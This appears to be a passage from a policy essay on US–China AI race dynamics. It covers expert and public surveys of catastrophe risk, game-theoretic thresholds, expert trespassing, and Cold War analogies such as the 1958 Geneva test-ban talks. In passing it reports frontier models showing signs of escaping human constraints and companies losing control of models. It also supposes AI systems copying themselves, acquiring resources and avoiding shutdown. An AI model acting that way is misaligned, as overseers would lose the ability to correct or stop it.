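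Official Chinese warnings about AI have become stronger. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. That month, China's economic planning agency also promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

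*Qiushi* is written mainly for Party officials, so the essay was probably not meant only to mislead Washington, even though a country that is behind could gain by frightening the leader. The essay is stronger evidence that the leadership will tolerate talk of extinction than that it has decided to act on it. It also weakens the claim that only Westerners worry about losing control of AI, and therefore the assumption that Beijing would race whatever the danger.

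China's conduct would reveal more about its aims if its own factories or foreign sellers supplied it with plenty of chips. If the government still put applications ahead of the largest training runs, its aims would differ from what many Americans assume. If the money went straight into frontier training instead, the earlier restraint would look more like the result of a chip shortage.

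## What specialists and the public believe

The behavior of the US and China is consistent with several games, so it helps to ask people directly how much they fear an AI disaster, how much they value being ahead and how far they trust the other side. Surveys can show how specialists perceive the payoffs and how much restraint voters might accept, but not whether an agreement would hold, because the respondents would not be the ones deciding whether to cheat.

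### Researchers' estimates of a catastrophe

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

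*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer estimates from a panel of AI experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. They answered once assuming slow progress, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and once assuming rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best people at intellectual and physical tasks. The table combines their answers with those from 2023. The last column, calculated from the crossover in the three-number model, shows how bad a disaster must be, compared with how good victory is, for the race to be a stag hunt.

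| Estimate | Chance of disaster | Disaster must be worse than victory is good by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in 2023, median | 5% | 19 |
| Researchers in 2023, mean | 16.2% | 5 |
| Expert panel in 2026, median, slow progress, by 2100 | 2% | 49 |
| Expert panel in 2026, median, rapid progress, by 2100 | 10% | 9 |

If a government considered disaster ten times as bad as victory was good, it would be in a prisoner's dilemma on the researchers' median estimate and in a stag hunt on their mean. This calculation is rough because the model uses the risk that the winner of a race loses control of its AI. But the researchers and forecasters estimated the danger from AI in general, including misuse, and some of that danger would remain if states slowed down.

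The difference between 2 and 10 percent does not necessarily measure what a slowdown would achieve. Forecasters did write that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but progress might also be slow because the technology proves difficult, and that world could be safer in ways a treaty would not reproduce.

Estimates also depend heavily on what counts as a disaster. The median expert on the same panel saw a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a similarly low threshold, under which a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. It surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They rated "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race and release unsafe systems, among the most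 severe of 24 risks. On average they saw a 16.6 percent chance that it would cause catastrophic harm within five years, and thought practical safeguards would reduce this to between 5 and 10 percent.

Answers also depend on who is asked. In a survey taken before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to nearly the same question as AI Impacts asked was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' median. People who fear AI are presumably more likely to attend such an event, and the wording differed slightly, since it asked about "unimpeded" development. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 AI models gave a median answer of 10 percent to the same question. Their answers varied far less than the researchers' did, but they are hardly independent, because the models were trained on much of the same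 writing.

Some scientists object to asking for probabilities at all. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed an existential-risk perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead asked researchers to name their biggest worry about AI. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 percent, while only 3 percent named existential risk and another 4 percent named alignment and control. The survey took place in the summer of 2024 and drew 4,260 respondents, fewer than one in twelve of those invited.

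These results are compatible with the 2023 survey. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about fraud. The open-ended question is a better guide to what researchers would raise with a politician. But a government deciding whether to race needs to know how large the risk of extinction is, even if most researchers worry more about other things.

### How much risk security professionals would accept

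For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security professionals between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Nearly half had experience in the Defense Department. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would kill at least 10 million people in a catastrophe by 2050, and gave the highest level of risk they would accept for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. Of those who answered both questions, 61 percent put the risk at or above their own limit.

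Respondents' low tolerance for risk explains much of this result. Only 40 percent put the chance of such a catastrophe at 5 percent or more. If those who answered both questions were typical, at least a third of the 61 percent put the risk below 5 percent and still thought it met or exceeded the most they could accept.

What the respondents would want the government to do depends on what they assumed about China, and the question, as the Institute for Security and Technology summarizes it, allows two readings. If they assumed that both countries would hold back, those above their limit have the preferences of a player in a stag hunt. If they assumed that China would carry on, they would rather come second than run the risk, a preference few American officials have stated in public.

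The sample is small, and 93 percent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they may not represent the people who run the Pentagon. The survey's funder, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. But the survey may understate current concern. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili says the survey closed before the recent incidents in which companies lost control of frontier models, and that these would have influenced the results.

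Fifty-four percent of respondents expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. Among the 42 who answered a separate set of questions on nuclear weapons, 72 percent wanted confidence-building measures on AI and 59 percent supported using AI to improve treaty verification. Support for such measures is easier to turn into policy than the view of the 61 percent, because neither country would have to slow down.

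### What foreign-policy experts expect

From April 30 to June 16, 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, collected 362 responses from its members and from partner institutes abroad. Respondents placed their forecast for the international governance of AI in 2035 on a scale that ran from each major country having its own competing framework to all of them following common rules with enforcement. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that more than 80 percent chose the fragmented half. The median was 29, where 100 means full coherence.

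This forecast of what governments will do is weak evidence of what they want. In a stag hunt, it could also be partly self-fulfilling, so widespread pessimism among the people who advise governments is itself an obstacle to cooperation.

*AI and the Next Global Order*, a Council on Foreign Relations questionnaire, asked what would have driven a binding global framework if one emerged by 2035. A plurality of respondents chose a bilateral agreement between the United States and China. Someone who thought such an agreement almost impossible could still have chosen it as the least unlikely route.

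Respondents to the survey rated how much each of seven events would shift their forecasts if it happened within three years. In the best-known result, more than 70 percent said that an accident with international repercussions would make governance more coherent. About as many said the same of a binding treaty. Brandt and Segal overstate the accident result in their summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, where they write that more than 70 percent consider a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. Respondents did not choose the most likely trigger or estimate how likely an accident was.

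The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62 percent chance of a major harm event by 2050, and a 50 percent chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035. Together, these imply about a 31 percent chance by 2035. A government that waits for an accident to make agreement possible would therefore probably still be waiting in 2035. Several of the formal models suggest that restraint would be harder to sustain by then.

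Of the CFR respondents who gave their location, 84 percent were in North America and only 3 percent in East Asia and the Pacific. More respondents rated themselves familiar with international relations (73 percent) than with technical developments in AI (39 percent). The results are good evidence of what the American foreign-policy establishment expects, but not of what the Chinese government would accept.

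### American voters and the lead over China

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but how many depends on where the pollster draws the line:

| Poll | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | Leading is extremely or very important | 43% |
| Pew, June 2026 | Leading is at least somewhat important | 77% |
| RAND, spring 2025 | Importance of 6 or more out of 10 | 72% |
| RAND, spring 2025 | Importance of 10 out of 10 | 37% |

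The first two figures are from Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, published in July and based on a survey of 3,488 adults. The others are from RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), based on a survey of 2,000. RAND calls its result a resounding yes, but Pew's similar answers could also be summarized as fewer than half of Americans caring strongly. Republicans and older people care most. In Pew's survey, 26 percent of adults under 30 said American leadership was extremely or very important, compared with 56 percent of those 65 and older.

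Americans do not agree on who is ahead, either. Pew found that 36 percent thought China was more advanced and 12 percent thought the United States was. In a 15-country poll by the British firm Public First, reported by Futurism, 51 percent of Americans said the United States was leading and 24 percent said China was. Pew let people answer that the two were equal, but the 18 percent who did are too few to explain the reversal on their own. Many people probably have no settled view, so small differences in wording or sampling can change the results. The confusion could still have political effects, because in Roussel and colleagues' model the state that is behind is less willing to pause. Voters who wrongly think their country is behind may therefore oppose a pause that would suit it.

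#### When safety competes with speed

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a Gallup poll in which 79 percent of respondents said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9 percent preferred maximum speed. The question about rules left out the possibility that China might overtake the United States as a result.

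Change Research, an American polling firm, asked 2,702 registered voters about that trade-off from April 3 to 7, 2026. A majority chose stricter AI rules even if that meant losing the lead to China, Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. But in the firm's March 2025 poll, most voters also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's development.

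The China argument changes some minds. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, support for developing AI as fast as possible rose from 19 to 33 percent after respondents considered the threat of Chinese leadership, though half still preferred limits.

These questions are about rules that America would adopt alone. A treaty would be easier for voters to accept in that China would have to slow down too, but they would also have to believe that China was complying. Only 4 percent of respondents in the New Majority poll had a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply. Inspections could partly replace that trust, although voters would then have to trust the inspectors.

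Support for a pause depends on the alternative offered. A Future of Life Institute poll (2025) found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers proved advanced AI safe. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's beat no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66 to 21. Both organizations favor regulation, and the second used volunteers from online panels, but the reversal occurred within one sample. It suggests that many supporters of a pause mainly want AI to be regulated.

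The AI Policy Institute also found 55 percent support for international coordination. Its chart labels the item "Coordinate with allies on standards", so the figure is weak evidence about support for a deal with China.

#### An experiment with arms-race messages

In a 2019 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested whether arguments about an arms race could change American opinion. All respondents read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some also read one of three news articles, chosen at random. One quoted a security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that a race could lead to catastrophic war. One of these quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

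Respondents then rated one statement favoring more investment in military AI even if it worsened the race, and another favoring cooperation with China even if the United States lost some of its advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both, and the two ratings were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). A player in a stag hunt could consistently hold both views.

Only the article quoting Musk had much effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent, according to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. The Hawking article gave a similar warning and had little effect, so the messenger or the framing may have mattered more than the danger. Testing three articles on two statements also gave six chances for an effect to appear, which is a reason to replicate the result. Attitudes toward both AI and China may have changed in the years since.

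Zhang and Dafoe also asked how likely it was that the two countries could cooperate on particular problems. The highest average answer was 48 percent, for making AI systems share human values. In the three-number model, if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, 48 percent confidence in cooperation would justify a pause at a 30 percent risk of disaster, but not at 15 percent.

### Opinion in China and other countries

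For its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy surveyed 2,000 Chinese adults online in July and September 2025, asking how threatening various dangers were to China. On a scale from 1 to 5, "uncontrolled" general or superintelligent AI scored 2.86, well below strategic competition with the United States, at 3.60. Nuclear war scored lower still, at 2.66, so a middling score is weak evidence that the Chinese public dismisses the danger from AI.

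By contrast, students at elite Chinese universities in an earlier survey ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, according to the Jamestown Foundation. They still leaned toward the view that safe AI requires cooperation between the two countries. The students were comparing causes of extinction, whereas the Tsinghua respondents were rating threats to China. An AI accident could harm China badly without killing everyone, and people may also rate a threat by how likely they think it is.

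In the Tsinghua survey, 79 percent of respondents agreed that the United States was trying to contain China's development. A government whose citizens believe this could struggle to win public support for an American proposal to slow AI development. But respondents' feelings toward the United States were fairly easy to change. Those who read no news first rated it 41 out of 100, compared with 50 for those who read neutral news about trade and 35 for those who read negative news.

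Polls are a weaker guide to which deals leaders could politically accept in China than in the United States, because Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections and respondents may be careful about what they tell a pollster. But Chinese leaders do pay attention to nationalist opinion, and a deal that looked like surrender would be risky for them at home.

*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in both countries. People in each country trusted their own government most on AI governance and the rival government least. People who thought AI benefited society and supported international cooperation had more trust in a wide range of actors, including the rival.

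Fear of AI does not necessarily lead people to favor restraint. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports how 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, judged six military uses of AI. Those who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of these uses, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The correlation does not show why, but people who think AI is dangerous may want their own army to have it before an enemy does. If so, publicizing the dangers without offering a credible agreement could increase support for a race.

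## Which expertise answers which part of the question

The argument that no state can slow down combines claims about software, armies, Chinese politics, satellites and treaties, and nobody is an expert on all of them. The table matches each part of the question to the people best placed to judge it.

| Part of the question | Best placed to judge | What they cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is loss of control? | AI researchers, especially those who test frontier models | Whether governments would act on the danger |
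| How large is the winner's advantage? | Military and economic analysts | How capable the winner's AI will be |
| What does the rival want? | Specialists on its politics who read its language | Whether inspectors would catch it cheating |
| Could anyone detect a breach in time? | Engineers and intelligence analysts | How small a breach would matter |
| Would an agreement be stable, given those answers? | Game theorists | Whether those answers are right |
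| What terms would states accept and keep? | Scholars of international relations and law | How soon the technology will outgrow the terms |

These experts can estimate how many people a disaster or a defeat would kill, but none of them can say how much worse the disaster would be. Whether domination by a rival is as bad as extinction is a value judgment that citizens and their governments have to make.

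### When a small disagreement decides the matter

Take the three-number model, with a disaster nine times as bad as victory is good. Suppose a government's China specialists see a 70 percent chance that Beijing would keep to a mutual pause. The best choice then depends on what its AI researchers report:

| Risk of disaster | How sure the government must be of Beijing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
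| 5% | No level is enough | Race |
| 12% | 81% | Race |
| 15% | 63% | Pause |
| 20% | 44% | Pause |
| 40% | 17% | Pause |

When experts disagree, officials should ask whether the competing answers lead to different choices. The government should pause whether researchers estimate 20 percent or 40 percent, so that disagreement doesn't affect the decision. Moving from 12 to 15 percent would reverse the decision, even though the estimates are only three points apart.

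By that test, the disagreement among AI researchers about loss of control matters most at present. In 2023, their median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. At 5 percent, the government should race however sure it is that Beijing would show restraint. If the researchers settled on 20 percent, the disagreement among China specialists about Beijing's restraint would matter most. The government should then race if the chance of restraint is 40 percent and pause if it is 50 percent.

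### Experts outside their fields

Experts often give confident opinions on parts of the question that fall in other fields, where they lack competence. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls this "epistemic trespassing". He gives the example of Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the idea and found no such benefit.

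Ballantyne defines an expert as someone with enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. He calls a question "hybridized" if it needs evidence or skills from two or more fields. Whether states can slow AI development is a hybridized question.

He considers three excuses for trespassing: that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that one's own evidence already settles the question, and that one's own skills carry over. He thinks people can seldom rely on any of them. Skills carry over less well than people think. In one study, researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number. Similarly, a person trained in game theory can find the equilibrium of a payoff table even if its numbers correspond to nothing in the world.

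The heads of AI companies go beyond their expertise when they judge whether a treaty is feasible. Dario Amodei, for example, has called a pause infeasible. He has excellent evidence about how fast models are improving, and probably about how a company could hide a training run, but no special knowledge of whether China would admit inspectors or what the Senate would ratify. Leopold Aschenbrenner's work at OpenAI likewise gave him little basis for calling a treaty fanciful. Both may still be right, and their reasons deserve an answer, but their positions in the industry add little weight to what they say about treaties.

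Scholars and officials, in turn, make claims about AI that fall outside their expertise. Arbel and Tokson, the law professors who object to the word "race", doubt that AI will improve itself explosively, because technological progress usually meets diminishing returns. That is a sensible starting point, but an AI researcher with access to a company's experiments could check whether returns are diminishing there.

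It can also be hard to tell which experts are judging matters outside their field. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security professionals, 70 percent said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that Melissa Hopkins, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, found more agreement among these professionals than among people who build biological AI models or have worked in laboratories. Each group has evidence that the other lacks, so the security professionals may be underestimating how difficult laboratory work is, or the biologists may be underestimating how determined an attacker would be.

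Ballantyne thinks experts may investigate other fields' questions, and he counts conditional claims as part of an expert's own work. Katzke and Futerman's main argument is one such claim: if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, then racing for it is extremely dangerous. They can defend that claim without knowing whether superintelligence would bring such an advantage. It becomes trespassing only if someone asserts the danger without the condition.

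### Von Neumann and Russell on war with the Soviet Union

Two of the twentieth century's best logical minds gave advice of this kind early in the Cold War. John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory, is famous for wanting to attack the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal. He is supposed to have said in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The quote is secondhand, from a 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine.

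His letters are better evidence. In 1951 he wrote to Lewis Strauss, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission, that in the lead-up to war each side's actions partly provoke the other's. This is close to what political scientists now call the security dilemma. He still concluded that a total war with the Soviet Union was very probable, and that the United States should therefore arm as fast as it could.

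Von Neumann could not have used game theory to work out how probable the war was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war in 1950 would have killed 20 million people and a later one 100 million. Attacking at once would then have reduced expected deaths only if the later war was more than 20 percent likely. A mathematician can calculate that threshold, but the actual chance depended on what Stalin and his successors wanted. Von Neumann's view of them came more from experience than from mathematics. He told a Senate committee in 1955 that he had been violently opposed to Marxism ever since he could remember, and especially since living under Hungary's short-lived communist government of 1919.

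Others made the same argument without mathematics. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) gave the case for preventive war, which was that American superiority in atomic weapons would never again be so great. People who want the United States to use its lead in AI before China catches up make a similar argument, which also depends on what the rival would do once it had caught up.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who is also said to have advocated preventive war, publicly recommended threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy or joined a world government. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes this threat from a call for war. In September 1945 Russell wrote in a letter that an American war on Russia within two years might save the world, but that he would not dream of advocating it.

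His estimate of how Moscow would respond changed over the next three years:

| Date | Russell's view of the Soviet response to a threat |
|---|---|
| December 1947, speech | "I am inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce" |
| March 1948, article | He ventured no opinion |
| May 1948, private letter | "I do not think the Russians will yield without war" |

Russell still endorsed the threat in the private letter, although he now expected it to lead to war. That policy differed little in practice from the one he had said he would not dream of advocating. By November 1948 he was publicly recommending a stronger Western alliance instead of an ultimatum.

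*Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* defends Russell by arguing that he threatened war to prevent it. That describes his purpose fairly, but he was not bluffing. In October 1945 he wrote that a Soviet refusal to join a world confederation would eventually justify war, and that a pretext "would not be difficult to find".

Russell based his policy on an analogy. Appeasement had failed with Hitler, so he thought it would fail with Stalin. Albert Einstein, who also wanted a world government, proposed inviting the Soviet Union and going ahead without it if it refused. George Kennan, an American diplomat who spoke Russian and had served in Moscow, thought Stalin much less adventurous than Hitler. The Soviet Union did not go on to attack the West, which fits Kennan's view, although Western deterrence may have been the reason. Kennan was the expert on this point. Russell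 was judging outside his field, and his skill in logic could not make up for that.

### The Geneva Conference of Experts

In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Geneva to study whether anyone could detect secret nuclear tests. Governments had asked the right people, and the scientists agreed on a report in seven weeks, but the report contributed to years of trouble.

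Underground tests were the hardest to detect, because their shock waves resemble those of earthquakes. Soviet scientists proposed a network of 100 to 110 control posts around the world. Western scientists calculated that it would take about 650 posts to identify 90 percent of one-kiloton underground explosions. The two sides then agreed on about 170 posts on land and ten ships, largely because the West had raised its main target from one kiloton to five.

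Seismologists can say how many monitoring posts it takes to identify a five-kiloton explosion, but whether a country would be safe if smaller ones went undetected is a military and political question. James Fisk, who led the Western scientists, asked Washington whether the risk was acceptable and got no answer. Engineers who design verification for AI can likewise estimate what it would take to find 1,000 hidden chips, but governments have to decide whether that many would be dangerous.

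The scientists also relied on data from a single underground test, an American explosion in 1957 code-named Rainier. Further tests in Nevada in October 1958, two months after the scientists finished their report, indicated that earthquakes of a given strength were about twice as common as the report had assumed, and that the main method of telling them from explosions was less reliable. The threshold above which the network would be good at identifying explosions rose from five kilotons to roughly 20. When American diplomats presented the new data in January 1959, Soviet diplomats accused them of looking for an excuse to send in more inspectors. James Wadsworth, one of the American negotiators, later wrote that the talks never completely recovered.

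Politicians had made matters worse by promising more than the scientists had. The experts had described a workable system for detecting violations, "with certain capabilities and limitations". The next day, Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, announced that "effective supervision and enforcement would be technically possible". He left out the limitations and added enforcement, which the experts had not studied.

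Herbert Scoville, a scientist at the CIA, also used the conference to judge what the Soviet government wanted. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, he noted that the Soviets had pressed for a network sensitive enough to detect one-kiloton explosions, which a government planning to cheat would be unlikely to do. He concluded that Moscow had no present intention of testing in secret and would openly abandon a moratorium first. The Soviet Union announced in August 1961 that it would resume testing, which fit his forecast. But his argument was weaker than it looked, because by Western estimates the proposed network would have identified only 5 percent of one-kiloton underground explosions, so the Soviets had given up little by asking for it.

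By 1962 American officials doubted that scientists could stay out of politics in such a setting. They decided to settle the technical facts within their own government and then send scientists to Geneva to explain them informally. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. In the final negotiations over an underground ban, the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered no more than three, a difference that seismologists could not settle on technical grounds.

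### Who pays for the advice

Makers of vitamin C tablets financed Pauling's campaign, according to Ballantyne. Many people who advise governments on AI also have something to gain. Heads of AI companies own shares that could lose value if AI development slowed. They may exaggerate their models' abilities when raising money and play down the dangers when facing regulation.

Other advisers have interests too. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) reports that foundations committed to AI safety pay for much of the unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts. Think tanks with government contracts and defense-linked donors have more influence in Washington. Chinese research institutes are often close to the state, so their Western partners cannot always tell independent analysis from official messaging. An adviser with such interests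 may still be right, but they are a reason to look for evidence from someone with different interests.

That is difficult for officials because AI companies own so much of the evidence. In 1958, the American and Soviet governments controlled the weapons laboratories and the records of their own tests. Today, private companies build the frontier models, employ many of the people who understand them best and decide what most outsiders may see, so an official may have to ask the company selling a model how dangerous it is. Even METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic, had to leave much of its most informative evidence out of its public report.

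Hiring from the industry helps only partly. Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, had worked at OpenAI. People with such experience know things that career officials do not, but they may share their former colleagues' assumptions. A government that employed its own evaluators and gave them a legal right to examine models would depend less on what companies chose to disclose.

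### Track records

Experts can show they deserve trust by making predictions that come true. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts of the Cold War disagreed fundamentally about how it was going. Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 political and economic experts. In a 2005 book, he reported that the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. They were also hardly more accurate on their own subjects than experts from other fields.

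That last result makes it harder to match questions to disciplines, because it suggests that a China specialist may forecast Beijing's actions no better than a well-read outsider. But specialists also know which speeches carry authority and what official phrases mean, and outsiders who forecast well usually depend on that knowledge.

Tetlock later found that some people, whom he called superforecasters, predict geopolitical events consistently well. But when Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, it would have been reasonable to expect what they promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

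Some forecasters greatly underestimated AI progress. In 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. By October 2026, according to Todd, it had solved hundreds of important ones.

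So knowledge of the field did help with forecasts about AI. Part of the difference may be luck, because people who work on AI tend to expect a lot from it, and AI happened to advance quickly in this period. The scores also cover mainly benchmarks and revenue. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment, and nobody has a record of predicting whether an AI system will escape control. A company head who correctly predicts the next model's test scores has not shown that they can predict Chinese foreign policy.

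The errors still matter to the race argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel thought a catastrophe was much more likely if AI progress was rapid. If experts systematically underestimate the speed of AI progress, governments should give more weight to the panel's higher estimate for rapid progress.

AI systems may soon do some of this forecasting. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) describes a tournament in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). But Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, and the most important questions about a treaty are conditional. For example, an answer to "If both countries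 signed, would China comply?" can be scored only if both countries sign.

### Working without an authority

A skeptic might conclude that none of these disciplines has earned any authority, because nobody has experience of negotiating a treaty to slow AI or losing control of a superintelligence. The boundaries of expertise are also in dispute. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, discusses who gets to define them. If only AI researchers may judge the danger of AI, people who chose to build it decide how worried everyone else should be. The post raises a good question, though it overstates Ballantyne's position by presenting it as a demand that people keep to their own fields.

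Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassing on another field is justifiable more often than most philosophers have recognized. But trespassers must know whom to defer to and how, which requires taking experts' opinions and the structure of their debates very seriously. By that standard, an economist may write about loss of control over AI after learning where AI researchers disagree and why.

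The skeptic is right that no discipline can settle the whole question, but some parts of it have better experts than others. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in a joint paper that it deserves trust when the subject has stable patterns and the experts get regular feedback. Engineers who test whether network traffic reveals a training run can learn within days that they were wrong. Specialists on Chinese politics may wait years, and forecasters of a decisive war between AI powers may never find out. Governments can therefore rely more on engineers' measurements than on anyone's confidence about who would win such a war.

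Kahneman and Klein used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried it on AI in 2023 with 22 people. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much toward the other, but they identified events before 2030 that ought to change their minds, such as evaluators finding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A government could use such a list to decide in advance which test results would make it seek a pause.

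Mixed panels help with questions that cross fields. Ballantyne suggests that experts who answer questions outside their field should test their answers on a colleague from that field. China Focus describes a dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing that has met twelve times since 2019 and produced a glossary of each side's definitions of AI terms. Negotiators who know what the other side means by a term are less likely to sign a treaty that the two sides read differently. However, such panels attract people who already favor cooperation. In Washington, the people who attend them mostly work apart from those who brief Congress on competition with China. A government would learn more from a panel that included Aschenbrenner's supporters as well as his critics.

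Panels also need to write down their assumptions. Two physicists calculated that the test ban would need 650 control posts. They stated the explosion size and the number of stations that had to record each signal, so their colleagues could change the target and recalculate. One of the two, Harold Brown, worked at a weapons laboratory that stood to lose work under a test ban, but others could check his arithmetic without trusting his motives. An adviser who says that an AI treaty is impossible could likewise state the assumed risk of disaster, breakout time and detection lag. An AI researcher, a military analyst and an engineer could then each challenge the number they know something about.
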